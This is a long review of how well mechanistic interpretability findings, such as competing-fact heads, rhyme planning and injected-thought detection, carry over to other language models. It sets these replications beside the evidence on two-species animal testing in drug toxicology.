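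In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested whether findings transfer to new models. They built an AI agent that reruns a study's code and tries its findings in new settings. They applied it to 30 research outputs, of which 10 were human-written studies and 20 were produced by AI agents.

The test was lenient, since a finding passed if it worked in at least one example on a new model, and the agent had up to three tries at finding a suitable one. Sometimes the agent checked only whether early layers had the same general function in the new model, which the human experts considered insufficient. All the failures to generalise were among the human-written studies, partly because their code was often tailored to one architecture, so a failure could reflect the code more than the finding. Bai and colleagues warn that a pass doesn't guarantee transfer either,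 so their results don't show how often findings survive.

### Competing facts in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama

Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. Ortu and colleagues (2024) reported that a few attention heads largely determine which answer GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B give. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*.

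Dotsinski and colleagues first had to replace the prompts. The original study was supposed to use only prompts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent, but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia prompts met that condition. With the new prompts, the main results held in both models. Attention contributed more to the outcome than the MLPs did, and a small number of heads in later layers dominated. The heads that favoured the true answer did so mostly by suppressing the copied one. However, the researchers found no support in Pythia for the claim that factual information sits at the position of the subject ("iPhone"), and they note that the original Pythia results don't support it either.

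The intervention also replicated in GPT-2. Multiplying two late heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. Ortu and colleagues had reported a rise from 4% to 50%.

Llama 3.1 8B also showed competition between the two answers, but its attention heads were much less specialised. Only one head strongly favoured the copied answer, and many heads each contributed a little to the true one. Switching off the copying head, or multiplying the attention of the two strongest factual heads by five, raised the share of true answers from 15% to only 22%.

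Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B, so size probably isn't the explanation, but the method might be. Dotsinski and colleagues looked for important heads with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate state into logits as if it were the final state. In Llama, it showed almost nothing for the first 15 layers, then attributed about half of the final logits to the last layer. They couldn't tell whether more heads share the job in Llama or whether the logit lens had missed the specialised heads.

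Their further tests on GPT-2 suggest the original finding was already narrower than it appeared. Over half the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and nearly all of these required naming the company that makes a product. The product's name usually contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". When the researchers sorted the prompts by topic, the intervention made true answers more common than false ones in only three categories.

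Rewording the prompt had as much effect as changing the heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the true answer on 50% of prompts without any intervention. Combining the question with the intervention raised the reported figure to 94%, but that excludes about 1,400 prompts on which the model gave some third answer. Including them lowers it to 64%. A claim about which heads settle the competition therefore depends on topic and wording even within GPT-2, so it is less surprising that the claim is weaker in Llama.

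### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers could change the ending by suppressing these features and injecting one for another word, but only at the line break.

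Jacopin (2026) tested this result in *Planning or Improvisation?* on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The experiments covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, and used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each write to several later layers.

In all seven, the intervention worked at exactly one position, as it had in Claude. But that position was the last token of the prompt, or in one case the token before it, close to where the rhyming word would appear. Intervening at the line break did not change the rhyme. The injected word became a likely continuation in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In the others, its probability never exceeded 0.009.

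Reproducing the single peak is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. When Jacopin injected random features, most also had their largest effect at the last token, though that effect was far smaller. An intervention at the last token acts directly on the next word, while an earlier one can affect it only through attention.

The prompts in this first test stopped just before the rhyming word, so the models had little left to plan. Jacopin ran another test in which the prompt stopped at the line break and the model wrote the whole line. With "around" injected, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with that word, but the lines usually still ended as they would have without the injection, as in "Around the town, she went about."

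This test also shows that a score can be misleading. Jacopin had planned to count the lines that ended in the injected word's rhyme group, and that count rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But a line that started with "around" and later repeated it would count as a success. Among lines without "around", the count fell from 17 to 0.

Since a transcoder might fail to capture a plan, Jacopin also tried a method that doesn't use transcoders. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced the entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that was identical except for a final word with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

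Jacopin describes the planning mechanism as "not recovered" rather than refuted. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models, and Hanna and Ameisen's results in Qwen3 suggest that planning strengthens with size. Anthropic's researchers also searched for features differently. They traced backwards from a completed line, while Jacopin looked for features that promote rhyming words, which tends to find features that act just before a word appears. Even in Claude, Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The replacement test makes a hidden plan at the line break less likely in Gemma 2 2B, but it covered only that model.

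The effect depended heavily on which feature was injected. In one combination with Qwen3-0.6B, one feature raised the word's probability to 3.5 times its baseline, and another raised it to 33,860 times, though that was still only 0.009. Someone who tried only the first feature would have reported almost no effect.

Jacopin also repeated an experiment by Maar and colleagues, who changed how often models rhyme by adding a fixed direction to their activations. This cut the rhyme rate from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, as in the original, but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. The direction was about ten times as long in Gemma, so the same multiplier changed the activations much more, but the effects were still opposite when Jacopin matched the size of the change.

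### Injected thoughts in Llama 3.1 405B

Lindsey reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can sometimes detect a concept planted in their activations. The researcher adds a direction representing the concept to the residual stream, then asks whether the model notices an injected thought. To count as a detection, the answer had to be coherent and had to immediately say yes and name the concept. At the best layer and injection strength, about 20% of trials met these criteria.

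A researcher outside Anthropic tried to reproduce the result on Llama 3.1 405B and posted the outcome on a forum. None of 400 trials met all four criteria, and none of 80 trials without an injection produced a false alarm. The model wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept when injections were weak, and named the concept but wrote nonsense when they were strong.

The 400 trials were spread over two concepts, five strengths and two prompt formats, so each combination had only 20. The chance of seeing no detections in one combination would be about 1% if Llama's true detection rate there were 20%, and 36% if it were 5%. The result is good evidence against an ability as strong as Claude's under the tested conditions, but it doesn't rule out a weaker ability or one that works for other concepts. The researcher also ran a compressed, 8-bit version of the model and used different injection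 software from Anthropic's.

The post tentatively attributes the ability to Anthropic's post-training. Another user replied by citing experiments on open models as evidence that apparent introspection comes from shifts in the uncertainty of the model's predictions and from information leaking from the context. The original poster answered that those experiments could not test a claim about Anthropic's post-training because they included no Anthropic model, and that only someone at Anthropic could run the decisive experiment. The other user agreed, but found it suggestive that large open models raise false alarms about as often as Opus 4.1.

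Their exchange shows a problem with any finding about a closed model. Outsiders can look for the mechanism in other models, but if they don't find it, they can't check the original model to see whether the finding was sound.

### Findings that held

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 3 27B and repeated the work on other models. The experiment used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one to the other, so Karne could change the script without changing the words.

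Sentences with the same meaning activated many of the same features. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts was 0.73. The same pattern appeared in the 1B and 12B Gemma 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, though the numbers changed. In Llama, the overlap between scripts was 0.48.

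Karne then tested the short labels that language models write for features, such as "political leaders". If the label is right, the feature should respond to that subject in any language. In a late layer of Gemma 3 27B, features that had responded to a sentence in both English and Russian missed an English paraphrase 7% of the time and the Serbian version 30% of the time. Some of this gap comes from choosing features already known to respond to the English original, but that can't explain why they missed Cyrillic Serbian 1.35 times as often as Latin Serbian. The 1B and 12B models showed the same ordering. Karne did not test the labels on Llama, so this second finding has held across model sizes but hasn't been tested in another family.

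Successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, are an older example of a finding that held across models. In 2023, Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also found a shared way of representing numbers, with features that track a number's last digit, and used these features to change the heads' output. This is stronger evidence than a matching attention pattern because it concerns how the heads work.

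### Mixed results

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues tested whether circuit analysis works on a large model. They studied how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and other methods from small models also worked on Chinchilla, and identified a small set of heads and MLPs with the most effect on the output. Some of these heads seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "the third item", but this only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random labels.

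Individual parts do not necessarily become easier to understand as models grow. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* collected more than 130,000 human responses to 767 units from nine image models. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

Some trends with model size hold only within a family. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes on a model's state at the end of the prompt to predict features of the coming answer, such as its length or which animal a story would be about. They compared ten models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the probes worked better on larger models, but the combined families showed no common trend.

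The agreement within families is unlikely to be due to chance. Two families had three sizes and two had two, so if size had no effect, a measure would rise at every step in all four families only once in 144 times (1/6 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2). But larger models have more layers, and Dong and colleagues searched the layers for the best probe, so larger models had more chances to score well. The probes also don't show planning in Hanna and Ameisen's stricter sense, since the prompt itself may reveal roughly how long the answer should be.

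Other size effects reverse depending on the subject matter. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the distances between tokens' internal states resemble distances along a tree. There are three ways to split four tokens into two pairs, and each split has a total, which is the sum of the distances within its two pairs. In a perfect tree the two largest totals are equal, so half the difference between them measures the departure from a tree. If the totals are 10, 9 and 6, the departure is 0.5. Yang and colleagues divided this by the largest distance between any two tokens to compare models.

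The next table shows how this score, measured in the final layer, changes from the 1.5B to the 7B model in two Qwen2.5 series. A negative number means the larger model is more tree-like.

| Prompts | General models | Mathematics models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.024 | +0.019 |
| Code | +0.021 | +0.093 |
| Common sense | −0.022 | +0.039 |
| Truthfulness | −0.051 | +0.031 |

Among the general models, larger models were less tree-like on code but more tree-like on truthfulness, so the conclusion about size would have depended on which prompts a researcher tested. Each series had only two sizes, so neither result is strong evidence about a third. Scores differed more between families than between sizes, with typical scores at 7 to 8 billion parameters ranging from 0.43 to 0.63. The pattern across layers was much more consistent, with the final layer more tree-like than the middle ones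 in every combination of model and prompt type.

### The findings side by side

The table combines these cases with the main ones from earlier sections. When researchers studied several models from the start, the second column lists the model or group the others are compared with.

| Finding | Original model | Models tested | What was claimed | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object circuit | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium, Pythia, OLMo 1B, OLMoE | Certain types of head detect the repeated name and suppress it | Same circuit in GPT-2 medium, a related one across Pythia sizes; different heads mattered most in OLMo 1B and OLMoE |
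| Directions that control the name | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 | Changing a few activation directions reverses the answer | Held in every model |
| Induction heads | Small attention-only models | Pythia, OLMo 1B, OLMoE and others | Heads that continue repeated patterns form early | The heads recur; their importance and later roles vary |
| Previous-token heads | Pythia-14M | Pythia up to 410M, nine seeds per size | They recur in timing and position | Timing held; layers varied |
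| Successor heads | GPT-2 | Pythia, Llama 2 | Heads promote the next item in a series | Held, along with features for a number's last digit |
| Word-meaning heads | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M | Ablating them harms the model's grasp of ambiguous words | About a thirtieth of the effect |
| Recurring neurons | GPT-2 | Four more seeds | The same neurons respond to the same inputs | True of 1–5% of neurons |
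| Combining reshufflings | One small network | Other seeds | Networks multiply matrices | Shared method, different representations; others dispute the method |
| Choosing "a" or "an" | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3 from 0.6B to 8B | Features for a later noun determine the article | Interventions worked at 4B and 8B; the features were rare below that |
| Response to small changes | Pythia, GPT-2 | Nine models from five other families | A formula predicts which changes affect the output most | Held, with typical errors of 15–23% |
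| Competing facts | GPT-2 small, Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B | A few heads decide between recall and copying | Competition held; specialisation was much weaker |
| Rhyme planning | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four models up to 2.6B | The model stores a planned rhyme at the line break | One effective position, but not the line break; no planned-word features found |
| Rhyme steering | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Adding a direction lowers the rhyme rate | The effect reversed |
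| Injected thoughts | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B | The model detects and names a planted concept | No detections in 400 trials |
| Features shared across languages | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B | The same meaning activates many of the same features | Held; amounts varied |
| Failures of feature labels | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B and 12B | Labelled features often miss the same subject in Serbian | Held; untested in other families |
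| Circuit methods | Small models | Chinchilla 70B | Patching and related methods find the important components | Methods worked; the explanation was partial |
| Probes for coming answers | Smallest model in each of four families | Larger models, up to 72B | Probes work better on larger models | Held within families, not across them |
| Tree-like distances | Qwen2.5 1.5B models | Qwen2.5 7B models | Size changes how tree-like the distances are | Direction depended on the prompts |

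Reporting the percentage of findings that survived would be misleading. Many rows contain one claim that held and another that didn't, so the percentage would depend on which claim one counted. There are also too few cases for a precise estimate. If ten findings out of a truly random sample of 20 survived, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%.

### Survival at different levels

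Behaviour often carries over between competent models, partly because researchers choose tasks that their models can do and drop models that fail. Outsiders can test closed models only by their behaviour. For example, the AI system that Wang and colleagues built for the Mechanist project found that models confuse facts with other people's beliefs. After reading that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may give Los Angeles as the real location. The system found such errors in GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, Pythia and OLMo models, but its evidence about which attention heads are responsible comes from open models. In Pythia-1B, ablating one head cut accuracy on questions about what a person believes from 86% to 34%.

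Types of component are also often found again in other models. Researchers have found induction, previous-token and successor heads in models that differ widely in size and design. This is partly because a model needs only one head that passes the test, and larger models have more heads to try. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024. It is harder to show that the head matters to the task, and Xu's experiments on the indirect object task found large differences between models on this point.

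Few studies have tested whether the same algorithm recurs across models, because this requires checking how the components work together. The indirect object identification circuit is the best-studied case. Tigges and colleagues found that its general algorithm held across Pythia sizes, but the evidence from other model families conflicts. Researchers still disagree about which algorithm small networks use to compose permutations.

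Findings about exact components, such as a particular head or neuron, survive least often. Training with a new seed can move a previous-token head to another layer, and very few neurons have a counterpart in every other run. Dotsinski and colleagues found that even within GPT-2, the most influential heads differ somewhat between topics.

The effects of interventions are the hardest to predict. Reversing the name in the indirect object task worked in every model. But rhyme steering had opposite effects in two families, and ablating the word-meaning heads did very little in a larger model. Some of this variation comes from reusing one model's settings on another. In Jacopin's experiments, the best injection strength varied by a factor of 25 between combinations of model and transcoder, so a test at one fixed strength could miss a real effect.

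### What separates the survivors from the failures

Findings that hold in other models tend to be less specific. Karne's ordering of overlaps held in Llama, but the overlaps were smaller. Trott's previous-token heads formed at a predictable time, but not in a predictable layer. A claim that something exists, or that one quantity exceeds another, can stay true when a claim about an exact number or location fails. Whether a finding holds therefore depends partly on how it is worded, and a vague enough claim would hold in any model but be uninformative. Picozzi's formula is an important exception because its precise predictions held in five new families, though it does not describe a learned circuit.

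Findings also seem to survive more often when the researchers who made them do the testing. Gould and colleagues, Karne, and Picozzi all tested their own findings in further models and reported success. Other researchers reported the clearest failures, which were in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 405B and the small rhyming models. Researchers may be reluctant to publish a finding that fails their own checks, and outsiders may find a failure more worth reporting than a success. Independent tests can also use different tools and settings, which gives them more ways to fail. But Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed most of another group's claims in the original models, and Rivière and Trott reported that the attention heads they had identified mattered far less in a larger model.

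A third difference is how varied the original evidence was. The competing-facts study relied heavily on product names, and its intervention had already worked poorly on other topics before anyone tried another model family. Changing the answer labels exposed a similar weakness in the account of Chinchilla. Both problems appeared when researchers tried new prompts on the original model, which takes less work than testing a new model and leaves fewer possible explanations for a failure.

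These three differences occur together too often to separate with so few cases. Karne's claim about overlap was loose, its author tested it, and the sentences covered many topics, so its success could be due to any of these. The rhyme-planning claim was precise and was tested independently, but the new models were also far smaller and the features came from a different search. Finding out which difference matters would require testing loose and precise versions of the same claims in the same models with the same tools.

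The evidence is most limited for large models. Llama 3.1 8B is barely larger than the Pythia model in the original competing-facts study, and Jacopin's models are much smaller than Claude. Only three cases in the table involve a model with 70 billion parameters or more. One tested methods, one used probes that can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, and one looked for a behaviour without examining its mechanism. None took a circuit from a small model and checked its parts, connections and ablation effects in a model of that size.

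## What testing in two or more species achieves in medicine

Drug developers have to predict how a drug will affect people before anyone has taken it. They normally test it first in two animal species, a rodent and a non-rodent. Toxicologists have compared animal and human results for thousands of drugs, so there is far better evidence on what a second species adds than on what a second language model does.

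### The two-species rule

The rule comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009), recommends repeated-dose studies in two mammal species, at least one of them a non-rodent. The animals should receive the drug for at least as long as the people in the trial will, although for trials longer than six months, six months of dosing in rodents and nine in non-rodents is generally enough. The US edition, FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials*, labels these recommendations nonbinding.

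The studies should show which organs the drug damages, at what dose, and whether the damage heals. Developers use the results to choose a safe first dose for people and to decide what to monitor during the trial. They usually raise the dose to the most the animals can tolerate, or until exposure reaches about 50 times what they expect in patients.

*An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology* (Bailey, Thew and Balls, 2013) explains that regulators expect tests in a second, non-rodent species to reveal harms that rodent studies miss. Agreement between species can also help predict harms in people. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) describes a 1962 comparison of six drugs in rats, dogs and people. Harms that appeared only in rats rarely occurred in people, and those that appeared only in dogs did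 so slightly more often. About 70% of the harms that appeared in both animals also occurred in people.

### Choosing a relevant species

A second species is useful only if the drug can act in it. This matters most for biological drugs such as antibodies, which often bind to a human protein but not to the equivalent protein in a rat. ICH's *Preclinical Safety Evaluation of Biotechnology-Derived Pharmaceuticals* (2011) defines a relevant species as one in which the drug is active because the animal has the drug's target. To find one, developers can start by comparing the target's sequence across species. They then measure how strongly the drug binds to each species' version of the target and check that it has the expected effect in that species' cells or in live animals.

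ICH normally expects tests in two relevant species, but accepts one if the drug is active in only one. It discourages tests in irrelevant species because they can mislead. For example, an antibody that binds to nothing in rats may look harmless in them even if it harms people.

The competence check has the same purpose in interpretability. Adding a model that fails it would make a study look broader without testing the claim.

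### How many human toxicities the animals foresaw

Olson and colleagues collected the best-known figures on what each species contributes. Twelve drug companies supplied 221 cases of human toxicity from 150 compounds. A case qualified if the toxicity had ended the drug's development, limited its dose, required monitoring of drug levels, or restricted which patients could take it. The companies checked whether their animal studies had shown harm in the same organ system.

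Tests in non-rodents, mainly dogs, predicted 63% of the toxicities, and tests in rodents, mainly rats, predicted 43%. Together, the tests predicted 70% according to the paper's main results, or 71% according to its abstract.

If the two species missed toxicities independently, both would miss 21% of them (0.37 × 0.57), and together they would catch 79%. The table compares the actual results with those expected under independence.

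| Which animals showed the harm | Actual share | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 27% |
| Non-rodent only | 27% | 36% |
| Rodent only | 7% | 16% |
| Neither | 30% | 21% |

Tests in rodents and non-rodents often miss the same toxicities. Rodent tests caught 43% of all the toxicities, but only 19% of those that non-rodent tests had missed (7 ÷ 37). Adding rodent tests therefore raised the share caught by 7 percentage points, less than half the gain expected from an independent test that also caught 43%.

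Olson and colleagues looked at why animal studies missed some human toxicities. Low doses were not the main reason, since about 90% of the studies in these cases had reached the highest useful dose. Differences in metabolism probably weren't either, since the animals broke down the drug in much the same way as people in 86% of the 29 missed cases with metabolic data.

Some misses came from the tests themselves. Rats and dogs can't report a headache, dizziness or nausea, and standard studies rarely include a test for allergic reactions. Animal tests failed to predict 9 of the 14 skin reactions. Adding a third species to the same kind of study wouldn't help much with these misses. Similarly, a researcher who repeats an unsuitable test, such as the one that missed Pythia-160M's induction circuit, in five models can get the same wrong answer each time.

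The benefit of a second species also varied by organ. All ten blood toxicities that animal tests predicted appeared in both rodents and non-rodents, so testing in either group would have been enough. Of the 35 digestive toxicities predicted, 16 appeared only in non-rodents and one only in rodents.

### The missing false alarms

Olson and colleagues included only drugs that had proved toxic in people. They acknowledge that their figures therefore don't measure how often animals react badly to drugs that people tolerate.

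This omission matters because a second species can add false alarms as well as correct warnings. Suppose each species reacts to 20% of drugs that are harmless to people, independently of the other. Then 36% of those drugs will cause a reaction in at least one species. If developers acted only on reactions seen in both species, false alarms would fall to 4%, but by Olson and colleagues' figures, they would catch only 36% of human toxicities instead of 70%.

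When testing for safety, it makes sense to take a sign of harm in either species seriously. A claim that a circuit occurs in language models in general needs to meet a stricter standard and hold in every relevant model that researchers test.

The gap in the drug data is hard to fill because developers abandon many drugs that look dangerous in animals, so nobody learns what those drugs would have done to people. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper in the debate over why drugs fail in human trials, points out that we can't tell whether those were the right drugs to abandon.

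### How much a clean result is worth

Bailey and colleagues, whose organisations campaign against animal experiments or seek to replace them, argue that researchers have used the wrong statistics. Sensitivity is the share of harmful drugs that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless drugs that it clears. A test that flagged every drug would have perfect sensitivity and be useless. They therefore combine the two measures into likelihood ratios:

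positive ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

inverse negative ratio = specificity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)

The positive ratio is the rate at which harmful drugs produce a warning divided by the rate at which harmless drugs do. The inverse negative ratio is the rate at which harmless drugs produce a clean result divided by the rate at which harmful drugs do. If either ratio is 1, the corresponding result doesn't help distinguish harmful drugs from harmless ones.

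Bailey, Thew and Balls (2014), in *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology*, calculated these ratios for hundreds of types of side effect, using public data on 2,366 drugs. The table gives the medians. The last column shows how a clean result would change the chance that a drug is harmless, starting from 70%.

| Species | Positive ratio | Inverse negative ratio | Chance of being harmless after a clean result |
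|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 253 | 1.82 | 81% |
| Mouse | 203 | 1.39 | 76% |
| Rabbit | 101 | 1.12 | 72% |
| Dog | 28 | 1.10 | 72% |

Multiplying the odds by the inverse negative ratio gives the last column. A 70% chance is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. A clean result in dogs raises the odds to 2.33 × 1.10 = 2.57, which is a 72% chance. Bailey and Balls (2019), in *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests*, put the average across these four species and monkeys at 74%. They conclude that the tests are not fit for purpose, since a clean result allows a drug to proceed to human trials. Their examples of drugs that unexpectedly harmed people in trials include fialuridine and TGN1412.

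The large positive ratios call for caution because they vary more than a hundredfold between side effects, and many come from effects that occurred with very few drugs. Leaving out these rare effects lowered the ratios considerably, especially for rats and mice.

The low inverse negative ratios partly reflect how strictly Bailey and colleagues matched side effects. This ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − sensitivity), which is about 1.10 when sensitivity is 9%. Olson and colleagues found a sensitivity of 63% for non-rodents, but they counted any harm in the same organ system as a match, such as diarrhoea in an animal for nausea in a person. Bailey and colleagues included many narrower effects, and side effects that patients reported after the drugs went on sale. As with a circuit, whether an animal result carries over depends on how exact a match the claim requires.

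### The industry's figures

In an analysis by drug companies, *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, Monticello and colleagues (2017) compared animal studies of 182 compounds with the first trials in people, organ by organ. Unlike Olson and colleagues, they included compounds that had not caused harm. Sensitivity was 48% and specificity was 84%. People showed harm in an organ in 43% of cases where animals had, and showed none in 86% of cases where animals had shown none. They concluded that the absence of harm in animals strongly predicts its absence in people.

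However, these figures imply that only about 20% of the comparisons involved human harm. Always predicting no harm, without any animal tests, would therefore have been right about 80% of the time. A clean animal result raised the chance of no harm to 86%. A warning was more informative, raising the chance of harm from about 20% to 43%.

Both sides are therefore describing much the same evidence. The industry emphasises the 86%, the figure a trial's organisers need, while Bailey and Balls emphasise how little the animal tests contribute to it. From Monticello and colleagues' data, they report an average positive ratio of 2.9 and an inverse negative ratio of only 1.5 to 1.6.

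The 86% also wouldn't apply to drugs that cause harm more often. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a clean result would be right only 62% of the time if half the comparisons involved human harm. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* studied 108 cancer drugs, which tend to be more toxic, and reports a median of 50%.

Monticello and colleagues found a benefit from using two species. A warning was more reliable when the rodent and the non-rodent both showed harm in the same organ, and a finding of no harm was more reliable when neither showed any.

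*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026), the largest recent study, analysed 7,565 drugs, including some that never reached the market. Most inverse negative ratios were again close to 1, meaning that a clean result in animals was weak evidence of safety in humans. The study comes from the drug company Johnson & Johnson, so doubts about clean results are not limited to opponents of animal testing. Findings of toxicity were more informative, particularly those from monkeys.

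Liu and Fan also found that specific warnings could be much more informative than vague ones. The positive ratio was 322 for immune-mediated hepatitis but 2.2 for "hepatotoxicity", which covers many kinds of liver damage. Vague interpretability claims have the same weakness, because they would hold in nearly any model.

### Six treatments for stroke

Animal studies are also meant to show whether a drug works, but in stroke research they have done this badly. Many treatments have protected animals' brains after a stroke, but according to *Feasibility of a Multi-Laboratory Model of Middle Cerebral Artery Thromboembolic Stroke*, none has succeeded in human trials. In 2019 the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke set up the Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN) to test candidates more rigorously.

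*Evolving Clinical–Translational Investigations of Cerebroprotection in Ischemic Stroke* lists the first six treatments: the drugs fasudil, fingolimod, tocilizumab and veliparib, the natural antioxidant uric acid, and remote ischaemic conditioning, which briefly restricts blood flow to a limb. Six laboratories tested them, and a separate centre assigned them to the animals. Researchers did not know which treatment each animal had received. *A robust and reproducible automated MRI pipeline for quantifying tissue outcomes* reports that the study included 1,772 mice and 670 rats that survived the surgery.

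The network first planned to use only young, healthy mice. After the first of four stages, it decided to include more varied animals, as *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* describes. It added aged mice, obese mice, and rats with high blood pressure in the second and third stages, and healthy young rats in the fourth.

Only uric acid remained after all four stages. It improved the main outcome, the corner test, which records which way an animal turns when it walks into a corner. But it did not improve the secondary outcomes, and Medical Xpress' *Research team describes new preclinical system to better turn lab discoveries* (2023) reports that the investigators recommended more animal studies before any human trial. A further analysis from the network, *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities* (2025),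 concluded that the benefit held across different groups of animals.

*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes an earlier trial of uric acid in people that found no overall benefit. A subgroup of 45 patients whose clots doctors had removed mechanically did seem to benefit, but the researchers chose this subgroup only after the trial. In animals, the network blocked an artery with a filament and withdrew the filament after an hour, which resembles mechanical clot removal, so uric acid might help such patients in particular. A new trial in those patients would test this.

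Eliminating five of six candidates suggests that the network's standards were demanding, but it doesn't show how much the second species contributed. The network also used several laboratories, concealed the treatments, and varied the animals' age and health, any of which could have exposed a weak treatment. We also don't yet know whether a treatment that passes will work in people. Every laboratory caused strokes in the same way, so a treatment that works only after that kind of stroke could have passed in both species.

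### When one species is enough

Regulators have begun to accept fewer animal studies where they can already predict the result. For biological drugs with two relevant species, ICH recommends testing the drug in both for up to a month. If the findings are similar, or the drug's mechanism explains them, developers can usually run the longer studies in one species, preferably the rodent.

The UK's National Centre for the 3Rs works to replace, reduce and refine animal research. Its *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies* counts 27,432 procedures on rats, 10,670 on mice and 2,082 on dogs in the UK in 2020 for repeated-dose toxicity tests alone. In a second phase, the centre is examining whether long-term studies in a single species would also be enough for drugs that follow the main ICH guideline.

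ICH has also relaxed its cancer-testing guideline. According to Citeline's *ICH Finalizes Guide To Cutting Down On Rat Carcinogenicity Studies*, developers can sometimes use existing evidence about a drug's cancer risk instead of running a two-year study in rats.

In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a plan to phase out animal-testing requirements for antibodies and some other drugs, and to make more use of computer models and human cells. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, under FDA guidance, developers of cancer antibodies that block PD-1 or PD-L1, proteins that restrain the immune system, may be able to submit an assessment of existing evidence instead of a toxicology study.

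These exceptions depend on what researchers already know about a drug, and interpretability researchers could choose which models to test in a similar way. If two Pythia sizes give the same result, testing another model family will usually be more informative than testing a third size, unless the claim is about how something changes with size.

### Why model sizes are more like strains than species

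Model sizes within one suite are more like strains of a single species than separate species. The Pythia models share a recipe and training text, so a peculiarity of that text could produce the same circuit at every size.

If a circuit appears in all ten Pythia sizes, that is good evidence that it isn't an accident of one run. But we would expect the same result whether the circuit is common to all language models or comes from Pythia's training data, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is 1, however many sizes we test. Testing a single OLMo 2 model could tell us more, because we would expect to find the circuit there only if it is common to all language models.

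In both fields, close relatives tend to agree. In *Predicting Human Drug Toxicity and Safety via Animal Tests*, Bailey, Thew and Balls (2015) compared animals with one another and found especially high positive ratios between rats and mice. Sun and Toneva likewise found much more similarity within the GPT-2 and Pythia families than between them. But rats and mice often react differently to the same drug, and Pythia-160M's indirect object circuit lacks one type of head that the larger Pythia models use.

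Separate model families are a better equivalent of separate species, but they aren't independent either. Most are transformers trained partly on the same web text. Their failures could overlap, as those of rats and dogs do, but there are too few replications to estimate how much.

The comparison is weaker in how parts are matched. A rat's liver clearly corresponds to a person's, so toxicologists can at least agree on which organ to examine, but attention heads have no such fixed counterparts in other models.

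The reason for using a substitute also differs. Developers test drugs on animals because it would be wrong to give people a drug of unknown toxicity. No such ethical concern prevents a researcher from ablating heads in a 70-billion-parameter open model. The researcher can restore the model exactly and repeat the experiment with new prompts, whereas toxicologists usually kill the animals to examine their organs. Finding a circuit from scratch in a large model still takes a lot of compute, but checking a few heads takes much less. Researchers can therefore use small models to decide what to look for, then check for it in the large model if its weights are available.

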